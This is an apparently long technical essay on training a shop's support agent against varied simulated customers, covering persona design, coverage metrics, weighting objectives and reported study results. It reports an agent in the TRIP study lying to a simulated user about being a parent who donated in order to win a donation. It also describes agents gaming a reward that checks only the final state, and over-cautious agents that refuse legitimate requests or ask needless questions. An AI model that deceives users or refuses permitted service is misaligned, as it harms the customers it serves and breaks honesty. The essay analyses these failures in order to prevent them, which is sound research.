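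The kind of behaviour used to build personas also matters. Personas built from a public collection of online purchases correctly predicted 14 click tests and 18 subscription tests, while those built from film ratings correctly predicted 13 and 12. For the shop's agent, the relevant behaviour is how people act in support chats. Few demographic details determine whether somebody will read out an order number or argue about a refund. If a persona says only "a 64-year-old retired librarian", the language model has to fill in this behaviour from stereotypes, so it is better to specify the behaviour directly, as in "answers one question per message and leaves after the fourth". Developers still need demographics to check whether the agent serves some groups worse than others.

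Benomar and colleagues also compared a pool of very active customers with long histories to a sample stratified across the whole customer base. The active customers were mostly educated homeowners, while the stratified pool had far more renters, younger people and people without a degree. The active pool did better on clicks (15 correct predictions compared with 12), and the two tied on subscriptions with 16 each. Many customers in the stratified pool had thin histories, and with fewer than about 20 recorded purchases the model fell back on generic reasoning. Using only customers with plenty of data will therefore produce detailed personas that don't represent the customer base, while including everyone will produce vague personas for the customers with the least data. Collecting more data from those customers addresses both problems.

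The study predicted which of two pictures people prefer on average. It involved no conversations or training, and it excluded tests without a clear winner. Its results support describing customers by behaviour, but they don't show that an agent trained with such customers would do better.

### Measuring coverage

A simulated population can include behaviour that real users rarely show, or lack behaviour that they do show. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) calls the first problem low precision and the second low recall. The paper compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found large gaps that varied with the model and the type of behaviour. Combining simulators with complementary behaviour matched real users more closely than using either alone, which is a reason to use more than one model to play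 the shop's customers.

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, combine both kinds of error in one formula. First they turn each conversation into 19 numbers, all computed from the user's messages, using the four behavioural dimensions of Zhou and colleagues:

- Communication style (eight features): words per message, the share of very short messages, politeness, formality, acknowledgments such as "got it", variation in message length, repetition, and phrases that belong to the agent, such as "how may I help".
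- Information (three): how much identifying information comes in the first message, identifiers per message, and the length of the first message.
- Clarification (five): expressions of uncertainty, expressions of certainty, pushback, requests to explain something, and other questions.
- Reaction to errors (three): emotional expressions, accusations, and changes of approach.

Each conversation is then a point in a space with 19 dimensions. Let H be the set of real conversations and F the set of simulated ones. The error has two parts:

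err = (average distance from each point in H to the nearest point in F) + (average distance from each point in F to the nearest point in H).

The first part is large if the simulated users miss some real people, and the second if some simulated users resemble nobody. To put the error on a fixed scale, the researchers divide by twice d, the average distance between pairs of real conversations:

coverage = 1 − err / (2d), or 0 if this is negative.

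Suppose we compare customers on one feature, the number of times they push back in a conversation, and three real customers pushed back 0, 2 and 4 times. The distances between them are 2, 2 and 4, so the average distance d is 8/3 and 2d is 16/3.

If all three simulated customers push back twice, the real customers who push back 0 and 4 times are each a distance of 2 from the nearest simulated one, and the real customer who pushes back twice is matched exactly. The first part of the error is (2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 4/3. The second part is 0, because every simulated customer matches a real one. Coverage is 1 − (4/3)/(16/3) = 0.75.

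If the simulated customers push back 0, 2 and 4 times, both parts are 0 and coverage is 1. If the developer then adds a caricature who pushes back 10 times, the first part is still 0, but the caricature is 6 away from the nearest real customer, so the second part is (0 + 0 + 0 + 6)/4 = 1.5. Coverage falls to 1 − 1.5/(16/3) ≈ 0.72. A complete population with one caricature therefore scores lower than three identical customers.

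Whether this penalty is right depends on H. The formula gives the same result whether the simulator invented the customer who pushes back 10 times or such customers exist but are missing from the recorded conversations. Chopra and colleagues took H from a study by Zhou and colleagues, in which adults in the United States role-played customers, so a simulated customer who behaves like a real shopper in Kenya could lower the score. Developers should collect the reference conversations as carefully as they build the population, and examine outliers before deleting them.

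The formula also doesn't account for proportions. A population of 100 simulated customers scores 1 even if 98 never push back, one pushes back twice and one pushes back four times. Coverage measures which behaviours the population includes, so the developer has to choose separately how common each one is. When measuring coverage over several features, the developer should also put them on a common scale. Otherwise, the length of the first message in words will outweigh a politeness rate that can't exceed 1.

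### Searching for a population

Chopra and colleagues use the coverage score to search for better personas. Their method, Persona Policies, follows Paglieri and colleagues in improving a program that writes personas, but evaluates the results using complete conversations instead of questionnaires. Given a τ²-bench task, the program generates a set of customers, selects which behaviours to switch on for each, and writes instructions for how each should talk. The method adds these instructions to the simulator's usual prompt, which still contains the goal and the facts.

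Besides coverage, the search uses a human-likeness score. The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees (200 here), to tell real customers from the default simulator using the 19 features. It classified 92% to 99% of test conversations correctly. A simulated conversation's score is the classifier's estimated probability that a person wrote the user's side.

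The search ran for up to 70 rounds. In each one, Gemini 3 Flash edited the program, which began with four behaviours (terse, skeptical, frustrated and ambiguous). The edited program wrote personas for five training tasks, and these simulated customers talked to an agent running on Gemma 4 31B. The number of customers per task rose from 5 to 8 and then 10, and the weight on coverage rose with it, because a few customers can't cover much. In a separate call, a language model read the most and least human-like conversations and wrote a critique to guide the next edit. To keep the search from settling on one style, the researchers sorted the programs by human-likeness and coverage and kept the best one in each region.

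The best programs replaced general traits with specific habits, such as splitting a thought over several messages, giving one piece of information at a time, or answering only the agent's last question. The table shows results on the shop's 40 test tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.1 playing the customers. The last column is the average of the four behavioural scores in the User-Sim Index.

| Source of the customers | Human-likeness | Coverage | Behavioural index |
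|---|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.112 | 0.132 | 50.8 |
| Personas from a single prompt | 0.283 | 0.261 | 50.1 |
| Program before the search | 0.394 | 0.213 | 51.8 |
| Program after the search | 0.657 | 0.608 | 68.3 |
| Real people | 0.956 | 0.614 | 87.8 |

Asking a language model for varied personas hardly changed the behavioural index, while the search raised it by about 17 points. The average of human-likeness and coverage rose by 33 to 62 points out of 100 over the default simulator, across three simulator models and both the shop and the airline. The default simulator is a weak baseline for coverage because it supplied one conversation per task, while the other methods supplied ten, and ten conversations can resemble more real customers than one. The personas from a single prompt are a fairer comparison because there were also ten of them.

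Real people score only 0.614 on coverage because a new person rarely behaves like anyone in the reference set on all 19 features. A simulated population that scores 0.608 therefore nearly matches real people on coverage, although its human-likeness is still well below theirs.

The researchers also showed conversations to people recruited through Prolific and asked whether the customer was human. They excluded four of the 20 judges for failing an attention check, and the remaining 16 rated 87 conversations. These judges thought the evolved program's customers were human 80.4% of the time, close to the rate for real customers, compared with 46.5% for the default simulator's customers.

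The human-likeness score is biased against real customers who write in full, courteous sentences. The classifier learned to separate people from a wordy, polite simulator, so three features of message length account for about two thirds of its decisions, and these customers look like the simulator. For a task in which a customer wants to exchange a fleece jacket, the evolved program wrote the customer as a frustrated retired teacher, who scored 0.975, and as a meticulous legal clerk, who scored 0.25. Some of the shop's customers surely write like the clerk. The coverage score helps keep them in the population only if the reference set includes people like them, and the search can still raise its score by making most customers terse and difficult.

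The evolved program itself pushes in this direction. Its prompt requires a description of how each customer will get in the way of a quick resolution, and a piece of information that the customer will "forget" or lose. Even the clerk, whose settings call for giving all the details at once, was instructed to withhold his email address. Another version of Yusuf has to forget that he wants a half-zip jacket and mistype his email address. If he never corrects these errors, the agent can't reach the right final state. The instructions are supposed to preserve the task, but a developer should check that an agent given the correct steps can still complete it.

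### What training with these customers achieved

Chopra and colleagues then tested whether such practice improves an agent. They fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B to imitate successful conversations, without reinforcement learning. They trained one version only on conversations with the default simulator, and gave another the same amount of training on a mixture of those and conversations with the evolved customers. They tested both on the 40 held-out shop tasks, with the default simulator and with the four difficult customers from τ-Trait.

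These are the agents' success rates, in percent:

| Customers in the test | Agent without fine-tuning | Agent trained on default customers only | Agent trained on default and evolved customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 65.0 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| Skeptical | 15.0 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Incoherent | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Impatient | 15.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Confused | 20.0 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Average of the four difficult types | 18.1 | 21.3 | 25.0 |

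The reported 17% improvement is relative. Success with difficult customers rose from 21.3% to 25.0%, just under 4 percentage points. Every success rate for a single type of customer is a multiple of 1/40, which suggests the researchers ran each task once with each type. In that case, the agent trained only on default customers succeeded in 34 of 160 conversations, and the agent trained on the mixture succeeded in 40. Five of the six extra successes came with confused customers and one with skeptical ones. If the conversations are independent, two equally good agents would differ by at least six successes more than 40% of the time.

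The airline results are harder to interpret. The paper reports that the agent trained only on default customers averaged 40.0% with difficult customers, but the four figures behind it average 33.8%. The agent trained on the mixture averaged 41.3%, so the gain is either about one point or about seven. In a table that combines the shop and the airline, the mixture gained about six successes in 240 conversations. The same table implies 63 successes for the agent without fine-tuning, but the separate shop and airline tables add up to 58. If the combined table came from a fresh run of the same tests, chance alone changed the total by five, almost as much as the training did.

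The results are encouraging, since training on the mixture did at least as well as default-only training with every type of customer in all three tables. But the evidence for better agents is much weaker than the evidence for more human-like simulated customers. The difficult customers were also simulated, and Chopra and colleagues leave testing the trained agent with real people for future work.

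### How many simulated users, and in what shares

No study has established how large a population a conversational agent needs. Figures from related problems suggest that adding similar users soon stops helping. Benomar and colleagues found that a random 500 of their 935 personas predicted A/B tests about as well as the full set, and even 100 did no worse. Predicting the average preference takes fewer personas than training, though, because a rare user hardly affects an average. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) presents a method for deriving personas from records of what people did. Quality improved as the method's training data grew from 100 to 500 users and barely changed between 500 and 1,000.

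*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) gives a likely reason. The researchers trained an assistant on simulated interactions and found that extra personas did not bring proportional gains. They concluded that many personas are superficially different copies of the same template, and that a larger set helps when it adds new activities, contexts and ways of expressing preferences. A good generator can delay these diminishing returns. When Paglieri and colleagues raised the population from 25 to 100, the volume enclosed by their evolved personas nearly doubled, so the added personas were covering new regions.

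In the theory of Rahman and colleagues, the number of partners needed depends on the task. Their games needed three, four or six, one for each best response. A shop might have a few dozen distinct ways to treat customers, and several simulated customers should call for each one in different words. Experiments with human partners in cooperative games offer more direct evidence about population size, though in a simpler setting.

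Measuring a population reliably also requires enough conversations. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tests whether various measures can tell a control population from one with a known fault, such as users who approve broken work. For that fault, the best measure in one of the study's own groups of measures ranked the control higher in 84% of random draws with 10 sessions per population, and in all of them with 100. For users who give too much information at the start, it did so in 69% and 92% of draws. With a bad measure, a larger sample can make the wrong ranking more consistent. The best measure from another evaluation method, VISTA, ranked the control above the population that approves broken work in 19% of draws with 10 sessions and in 1% with 100.

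The shares matter as much as the number. Suh and colleagues took their persona guidelines from an analysis of how real users behave, and then chose among them and a default guideline with equal probability. Their simulated users therefore did things that real users do, but in proportions the researchers had set. A developer with logs can combine the two approaches by giving each of K kinds of customer the share

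½ · (share in the logs) + ½ · (1/K).

If half of the training episodes follow the frequencies in the logs and half are split evenly among 20 kinds of customer, a kind that makes up 0.1% of the logs gets 2.55% of training, or 2,550 of 100,000 episodes instead of 100. A kind that makes up 30% of the logs gets 17.5%. A kind that never appears in the logs still gets 2.5%, if the developer has thought to include it. The half-and-half split is arbitrary, and giving the logs more weight reduces the risk that the agent expects trouble from everyone.

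After training, the developer should report the agent's success with each kind of customer, along with an average weighted by each kind's share of the logs. The average estimates how well the agent would do with today's customers. The separate figures show which customers it would fail, including people who have so far avoided the chat.

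## Training one policy against many simulated users

The shop's developer must then train a single agent to serve everyone in the population. Behaviour that helps with one kind of customer may hurt with another, so the developer must choose how to combine the scores from different customers, and reasonable choices can lead to different agents.

### What to maximise

Suppose 70% of the shop's customers are cooperative, 20% are terse and 10% are adversarial. Policy A asks for all the details at once and accepts customers' claims without checking them. Policy B asks for one thing at a time and checks every claim, which is so slow that some cooperative customers leave. The success rates below are made up. Success with an adversarial customer means a correct refusal.

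| Customer | Share | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 70% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Terse | 20% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial | 10% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Ordinary domain randomization maximises the average success rate over the population, weighting Jₖ(π), the success rate of policy π with customers of kind *k*, by their share νₖ. Policy A scores 0.7 · 0.90 + 0.2 · 0.50 + 0.1 · 0.20 = 0.75 and policy B scores 0.725, so training would favour A, which gives in to four out of five adversarial customers. With equal shares, B would score 0.683 and A 0.533. Small errors in the shares can also change which policy scores higher. If 15% of customers were adversarial and 65% cooperative, B would be slightly ahead.

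A developer who doesn't trust the shares can instead maximise the worst case, the lowest of the Jₖ(π). B then wins by 0.60 to 0.20. This objective depends only on the worst-served kind of customer, so a policy that succeeded with 61% of every kind would beat B, even though it would fail 39% of cooperative customers compared with B's 25%.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2017), a method for training simulated robots, compromises by maximising the average score over the worst fraction of episodes. Each round, it runs the policy under many different physics settings and learns only from the lowest-scoring episodes, such as the bottom tenth. The researchers trained on all episodes at first and narrowed the selection later. In the shop example, the worst-served 20% of customers under either policy are all the adversarial ones and half of the terse ones, so A scores (0.20 + 0.50)/2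 = 0.35 and B scores 0.65. B scores higher until the fraction reaches about 83% of customers.

The shop scores each conversation 0 or 1, so it can't copy this method directly. The worst tenth of a batch would all score 0, and an algorithm that learns by comparing scores learns nothing when they are all the same. The developer would have to rank kinds of customer by their average score over many conversations, then train on all the conversations, good and bad, with the lowest-ranked kinds.

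Another option is to start from the real shares and let the training weights move towards the customers the policy fails. One common rule updates the weight wₖ of each kind after every round:

wₖ ← wₖ · exp(η · (1 − Jₖ)), then rescale so that the weights add up to 1.

Here η sets how fast the weights move. With η = 1 and policy A's success rates, one round changes the weights from 70%, 20% and 10% to about 58%, 25% and 17%. With those weights, B already leads by 0.71 to 0.68.

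This rule doesn't distinguish customers the policy handles badly from customers no policy could handle, so it would give more and more training to tasks that the simulated customer's own errors have made impossible. The developer can avoid this by replacing 1 − Jₖ with the shortfall from the best known result for that kind of customer, such as the success rate of a policy trained on that kind alone. If that specialized policy succeeds only 60% of the time, that kind stops getting extra weight once the main policy also reaches 60%.

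### Widening the range

All of these objectives assume that the developer fixes the range of customers in advance. OpenAI's robotics team let the range grow in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single setting of the simulated physics. It regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and measures the policy's performance there. The range widens if the policy does well enough and shrinks if it does badly.

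The shop's developer could widen the range of customers' patience in this way. Training might start with customers who answer eight or nine questions before leaving. When the agent succeeds with 80% of those who answer exactly eight, the program adds customers who answer seven, and so on. Unlike the friction of a robot's joints, patience has a natural stopping point, because the earlier comparison with people shows how soon real customers leave. The range should also stop where the task becomes impossible.

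The reason for starting easy is a practical one. GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, gets no information from a set of attempts that all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts and a success rate of *p*, the chance of a mixed set is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 83% when the policy's success rate is 0.2 and 57% when it is 0.9, but only 15% when it is 0.02. If a developer adds very difficult customers at the start of training, most sets of attempts with those customers will therefore teach the policy nothing. All eight attempts should also use the same simulated customer. Otherwise an attempt may look good only because it drew a cooperative one.

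Sampling and weighting are separate choices. A developer can train on equal numbers of all three kinds of customer, so that the policy gets enough practice with the adversarial ones, and still optimize average performance over real customers. To do so, the developer multiplies the learning signal from each conversation by that kind of customer's share of real customers divided by its share of training conversations. In the example, a conversation with a cooperative customer would get a weight of 2.1 (0.7 / 0.333), one with a terse customer 0.6 and one with an adversarial customer 0.3.

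### Compromise and adaptation

Policies A and B each treat every customer the same way. If the agent were told which kind of customer it faced, it could use A's manner with cooperative customers and B's with the rest, for an average success rate of 0.83. It isn't told, but it can often infer the kind from the conversation. Suppose an adaptive policy does this and loses 0.02 with each kind, because it sometimes guesses wrong or spends a turn finding out. Its success rates with the three kinds are then 0.88, 0.68 and 0.58.

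| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Adaptive policy | Told the customer's kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over real shares | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Equal shares | 0.533 | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| Worst-served 20% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Worst kind | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The adaptive policy does much better on average than the other two. But B scores higher on the worst-case objective, because it does 0.02 better with adversarial customers and the objective doesn't count the 13 points that the adaptive policy gains with cooperative ones. Strict worst-case training is therefore risky for a developer who wants an adaptive agent. Averaging over the worst-served half of customers instead would be enough to favour the adaptive policy.

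A policy that could not remember the conversation would have to compromise. Even if it switched between A and B at random, its average would lie between 0.725 and 0.75. A policy that remembers can reach 0.81 by using evidence about the customer. If 10% of cooperative customers, 80% of terse ones and 20% of adversarial ones write three words or fewer in a message, then one such message raises the chance that the customer is terse from 20% to 64%. A second raises it to 92%, assuming that each customer's messages vary independently. By then the agent can safely ask for one thing at a time.

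Training on a distorted population also skews an adaptive policy's estimates of which kind of customer it is serving. By the same calculation, a customer whose opening message is longer than three words has about an 11% chance of being adversarial at the real shares. A policy trained on equal numbers of the three kinds would put the chance at 42%, which could lead it to treat ordinary polite customers with suspicion. The reweighting described above corrects this by giving errors with cooperative customers the same weight in training as they have in the shop.

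The theory of domain randomization gives a more general version of the argument. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* bounds the gap between the policy that domain randomization finds and the best policy for the real environment. Its proof reduces this problem to designing an algorithm that learns efficiently in an environment it has never seen. If such an algorithm exists, a policy with memory can behave like it and so do well in every simulation without being told which one it is in.

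A simplified version of the reasoning takes one line. Call the policy's loss with one kind of customer the difference between its success rate and the best possible for that kind. No loss can be negative, so the average loss is at least νₖ times the loss with kind *k*, and therefore

loss with kind *k* ≤ average loss / νₖ.

The adaptive policy's average loss is 0.02. Adversarial customers make up 10% of the training, so their loss can be at most 0.2. For a kind of customer that makes up 1%, the limit would be 2, which is no constraint because a success rate can't fall by more than 1. So a good average protects only customers who make up a substantial share of the training. The argument also doesn't cover kinds of customers that the developer never thought to simulate.

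Conversations are also short. A robot controller may act for thousands of steps, so it can use the first fifty to find out how slippery the floor is. The shop's agent might have only six messages, and if a customer reveals after the fifth that he wants a forbidden refund, the agent has little time to adapt.

### Dialogue systems from 2021 to 2023

Researchers began training dialogue systems on several simulated users before large language models became dominant. These systems were small neural networks that chose from a fixed list of actions, such as asking for a price range or confirming a booking, and most were trained from scratch. Their success rates are a poor guide to how current agents would perform, but the comparisons between training methods are still informative.

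Tang and colleagues tested how much user variety is useful on MultiWOZ, where one conversation may involve booking a hotel and then a train. A rule-based simulator first played a complete conversation with the system. One of the learned user models then took over for a few turns from a randomly chosen point in that conversation, and the system trained on both versions. In a variant with full diversification, learned models played the user from start to finish. The table shows the percentage of successful conversations for three learning algorithms.

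| Learning algorithm | Rule-based simulator only | Full diversification | Short takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 74.4 | 72.1 | 85.2 |
| PPO | 77.9 | 69.0 | 84.5 |
| GDPL | 86.5 | 72.8 | 93.2 |

Full diversification made all three systems worse, with GDPL losing almost 14 points, while short takeovers improved all three. The best results came with five learned models, takeovers of five turns, and one turn with a learned model for every five with the rule-based simulator. Raising any of these numbers beyond that reduced success.

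The test used only the rule-based simulator that the systems had trained on, and no people took part. The gain shows that a little variety in training can help even with familiar users, but the test did not show whether it helps with unfamiliar ones, which was the purpose of the variety.

In *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained one system on four user simulators and kept three others for testing. They called the approach MUST. Six of the seven simulators were the restaurant-search simulators of Shi and colleagues, and they added a seventh built on GPT, an early language model. The system gained 1 point for each successful conversation, lost 1 point for each failure, and lost 0.1 points for every extra turn.

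The researchers compared three ways of training a system with four simulators. The first trained a single new simulator on conversations from all four, then trained the system with it. The second picked one of the four at random for each conversation. The third measured the system's success with each simulator every 2,000 conversations, using 200 test conversations per simulator, and then trained the system more with the simulators with which it did poorly. Five volunteers also each held ten conversations with every system, using goals from MultiWOZ. The results are success rates in percent.

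| Trained against | Three unseen simulators | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with template sentences | 80.7 | 76 |
| Rules with sentences from recorded dialogues | 92.3 | 84 |
| Neural network with template sentences | 72.3 | 34 |
| GPT | 81.8 | 58 |
| One simulator trained on a mixture | 91.3 | 90 |
| Four simulators, equal shares | 93.4 | 92 |
| Four simulators, adaptive shares | 94.7 | 92 |

The system trained on the neural network simulator had a large sim-to-real gap, succeeding in 99% of conversations with that simulator and 34% with people. The systems trained on four simulators averaged 91.6% with those four and reached 92% with people.

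The advantage over the best single simulator is much less certain. With 50 conversations per system, 84% and 92% are 42 and 46 successes, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance could also explain the 2.4-point advantage on unseen simulators, though less easily. The experiment does show that choosing the wrong simulator can severely hurt performance, and that training on several made the choice less important. The volunteers were also favorable test users, because the researchers had told them how task-oriented dialogue systems work and how to judge success, and their goals all came from the same collection that had shaped some of the simulators.

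In the same study, training on three kinds of simulated user did not prepare a system for a fourth that talked differently. Liu and colleagues trained another pair of systems without the simulator that uses sentences from recorded dialogues, then tested them on it. They succeeded in about 55% of conversations, compared with 54% for a system trained on the template simulator alone and about 89% when the recorded-sentence simulator was included in training. The benefit of including it carried over to a related simulator that generated its own sentences, where success rose from about 81% to 96.5%.

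The adaptive method reached its final level sooner than equal shares did, but ended up at nearly the same place. Its rule deserves a closer look, because a developer might be tempted to copy it. Let xₖ be the success rate with simulator *k*, Tₖ the number of times training has used it, and *t* the number of conversations so far. The program computes

zₖ = 1 / (xₖ + √(2 · ln t / Tₖ) − 0.75 · lowest success rate)

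and gives simulator *k* a share proportional to zₖ. A low success rate makes the denominator small and the share large. The rule can be severe. With policy A's success rates from the shop example, and leaving out the square root, the adversarial customers would get 83% of the training and the cooperative ones less than 6%.

The square-root term comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies how to divide attempts among options of unknown value, and there it encourages trying neglected options. In this formula it does the opposite, because a small Tₖ makes the denominator larger and the share smaller. The effect is slight after thousands of conversations, and a variant that adds the term after the inversion, where it works as intended, learned about as fast. The rule also gives a larger share to simulators whose difficulty training can't remove. No system exceeded 82.5% success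 with the GPT simulator, and at the final success rates the formula would give that simulator the largest share, about a third. During training, however, the simulator with recorded sentences received the most, 45.1%.

### Inferring what kind of user it is

By 2024 researchers could use large language models on both sides of the conversation. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to haggle with a seller over a second-hand item and to try to persuade someone to donate to a charity, two tasks where the user's interests conflict with the agent's. GPT-3.5 wrote the agent's messages, and a small network, the only part that was trained, chose the next strategy, such as proposing a new price or telling a personal story.

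The training method, TRIP, has two parts. The first is a population of 40 simulated users, which combine five personality traits with four decision-making styles. They also have instructions on how to resist, for example by questioning the charity's honesty, claiming to be short of money or stalling. In the second part, a language model infers at each turn what the user wants and will probably do next, and the network receives this inference along with the conversation.

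The researchers tested the agent on 300 simulated users and then removed the parts one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent, where success means a deal or an agreement to donate.

| Training users | Infers the user's state | Negotiation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 58.6 | 32.3 |
| One | Yes | 57.7 | 44.0 |
| 10 | No | 63.8 | 47.0 |
| 10 | Yes | 67.0 | 47.3 |
| 40 | No | 69.9 | 51.3 |
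| 40 | Yes | 68.9 | 55.3 |

The first row is an earlier method, PPDPP, with the same kind of network. In persuasion, going from one simulated user to 40 added 19 points without the inference step and 11 with it. The inference step helped a good deal with one user but added only 4 points with 40 users. In negotiation it made almost no difference, apart from getting the agent slightly better prices. One explanation is that the network already saw the whole conversation, so with varied users it could learn to adapt without the inference step.

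Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agent adapted by comparing the sequences of strategies it used with different users. Compared with the earlier method, its sequences were more alike for users with the same persona and less alike for users with different personas. An agent following a compromise policy would have used similar sequences with everyone.

In one of their examples, though, the agent lied to get a donation from a simulated user with a neurotic personality. She had said that she had children to support, and the agent wrote that it was a parent too and had given $100. The reward counted only the promise to donate, so nothing in training discouraged lying. A policy that adapts to people will also learn which people a false story works on. The shop's database check wouldn't catch this kind of lying either, because an agent that invents a deadline to hurry a hesitant customer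 into the right exchange would still receive the full reward.

For the first 400 of 1,000 training conversations, the agents trained with varied users learned more slowly than the agent trained with a single user. After 500 conversations they stabilised and overtook it, and in negotiation the single-user agent got worse after about 600. A developer who compares the two methods after a short trial run could therefore pick the wrong one.

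Twenty crowdworkers then talked with TRIP, the earlier method and GPT-3.5 without a strategy network, in 50 conversations per agent. TRIP did best on both tasks. The earlier method did not consistently beat plain GPT-3.5. In negotiation, it made more deals than GPT-3.5 but took more turns. The test left out the versions of TRIP without the population or without the inference step, so it can't show which of the two made the difference.

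A recommender system that serves the same people day after day has more time than a support agent to learn how each one responds. *Sim2Rec* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy for such systems, with the aim of keeping users engaged over the long term. Past logs hold too little about each person to build one accurate simulator, so the method uses a set of simulators, each based on a different plausible pattern of user responses. A recurrent network, which reads a user's history step by step and keeps a running summary, learns to recognise which pattern applies. The policy bases its recommendations on this summary.

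The alternative is a single conservative policy that is acceptable under every simulator, like policy B in the shop. Chen and colleagues argue that recognising the user avoids the performance loss of such a policy, and they tested their method with synthetic users and on a ride-hailing platform. The result transfers only partly to a support chat. A platform that serves the same person every day can correct a wrong guess the next day, but the shop's agent may talk to a customer only once a year. If the shop keeps past chats, the agent could begin with a summary of them, though a customer who was angry about a lost parcel in March may be calm in June.

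Training current language models on varied users has so far given mixed results. In the food-delivery study, *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, ordinary GRPO with varied merchants helped only a little. The large gain came when the model learned from a version of itself that could read the merchants' hidden concerns, which in effect trained it directly to infer those concerns from the conversation. The model could already see the conversation, but that memory alone was not enough, and the score at the end gave too little information about which clue it had missed. Fine-tuning on the evolved customers of Chopra and colleagues also brought only a small gain.

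The shop's equivalent would be to give a copy of the agent the simulated customer's profile during training ("will answer two more questions", "has lost the order number") and train the real agent to reply as the copy does. The copy must not get information that no conversation could reveal. If it refuses a refund because the profile describes the customer as lying, the real agent will learn to refuse honest customers who say the same things.

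### What can go wrong during training

An agent in training can get better on average while getting worse for some customers. The developer should therefore keep a fixed panel of simulated customers, run every saved version of the agent against it, and look at the results for each kind of customer.

Liu and colleagues showed how quickly a system can forget how to handle easy customers when it trains with one simulator after another. After training with the two rule-based simulators, their system succeeded in 93.0% of conversations with the one that uses recorded sentences. That fell to 59.5% after further training with the neural network, and to 47.5% after GPT. With the template simulator, success fell from 97.0% to 75.5%. Changing the order of the simulators reduced the forgetting but did not prevent it. The simplest protection is to mix all kinds of customer in every batch. When the weights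 shift during training, each kind should keep a minimum share, so that a rule like the one above can't reduce cooperative customers to 6%.

The panel should include a very ordinary customer, who writes something like "Hi, I'd like to return order 4417, refund to my card please". If the agent's success rate with this customer drops by several points while its average across the panel rises, learning to handle difficult customers has started to make it worse with ordinary ones.

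**Over-cautious replies.** An agent that has met many adversarial customers may ask for proof that the rulebook doesn't require, refuse borderline but legitimate requests, or pass customers on to a human employee. This may not show in the average score, because the same caution raises the agent's score with adversarial customers. The pairs of customers who behave alike and differ only in a fact such as the delivery date can be used to test for it. If the agent refuses the honest member of the pair more often than it did before training, the adversarial share is too high or the reward for correct service is too low. Long apologies and repeated warnings are also signs of over-caution, and they can appear before any success rate changes.

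Simulated customers who withhold information teach the agent to ask questions, but it may also ask when the answer is already in the customer's first message or in the database. The program can count these needless questions by checking each question against the facts the customer has given and those a tool call would return.

A small penalty per turn discourages unnecessary questions. With the rewards of Liu and colleagues, success and failure differ by 2 points and each extra turn subtracts 0.1, so a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. If the shop's agent gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, a penalty of 0.1 per turn would require a gain of more than 10 percentage points. That is too strict for a question such as "Do you want the refund on your card or as a gift card?" when nine out of ten customers choose the card. A penalty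 of 0.02 would let the agent ask it and still discourage asking for an order number twice. The developer shouldn't penalize the confirmation that the rulebook requires, or the agent will learn to skip it, and the check of the final database won't detect the omission.

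## Training the simulators together with the policy

The policies described so far trained against fixed simulators. Using several simulators makes the patterns in their replies harder to exploit, but a policy can still learn those patterns over a long training run. Two newer methods address this, either by making each simulator's replies less predictable or by training the simulators along with the policy so that the patterns keep changing.

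### Simulator collapse

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, attribute the problem to "simulator collapse". A language model playing a user tends to repeat a few typical replies, which is known as mode collapse. The policy learns strategies that work on those replies but does poorly with other simulators and with real people.

Mode collapse starts in the simulator's own training. Developers usually finish a chat model by having raters compare its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, so the model learns to give the most typical answer. That may suit an assistant, but a model simulating a shop's customers needs to give varied answers, as real customers do.

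A small made-up calculation shows what this does to the shop's agent. Suppose that when the agent asks for an order number, 90% of simulated customers supply it at once, but only 40% of real ones do. Strategy A asks for the number and relies on it. It succeeds with 95% of the customers who supply the number and 20% of those who don't. Strategy B looks up the order by name and postcode, and succeeds with 80% of customers of either kind. Strategy A's success rates are then

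simulated customers: 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.20 = 0.875

real customers: 0.4 · 0.95 + 0.6 · 0.20 = 0.50.

A beats B by 7.5 points in simulation, so training favours A, and the shop gets an agent that fails half its customers when B would have failed a fifth. The simulator doesn't have to match the real 40% to prevent this. A beats B only if more than 80% of customers supply the number, so a simulator in which 70% did so would steer training towards B.

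A policy with memory could try A and switch to B when the customer hesitates, but it has to practise the switch, and chances to practise become rarer as conversations get longer. If a conversation has five turns with the same percentages and independent replies, 7.8% of real customers never give the typical reply (0.6⁵), compared with 0.001% of simulated customers (0.1⁵), or about one episode in 100,000.

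Yu and colleagues found that a policy trained against one simulator also loses diversity in its own behaviour. Once the shop's agent uses strategy A in nearly every attempt, the learning algorithm has hardly any attempts with B for comparison, so bringing in more realistic customers late in training may not help.

Nicholas Tomlin's blog post *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* gives an example from tutoring. A language model playing a student already understands the subject, so almost any explanation satisfies it. A tutor trained against this student has no incentive to learn to explain things well.

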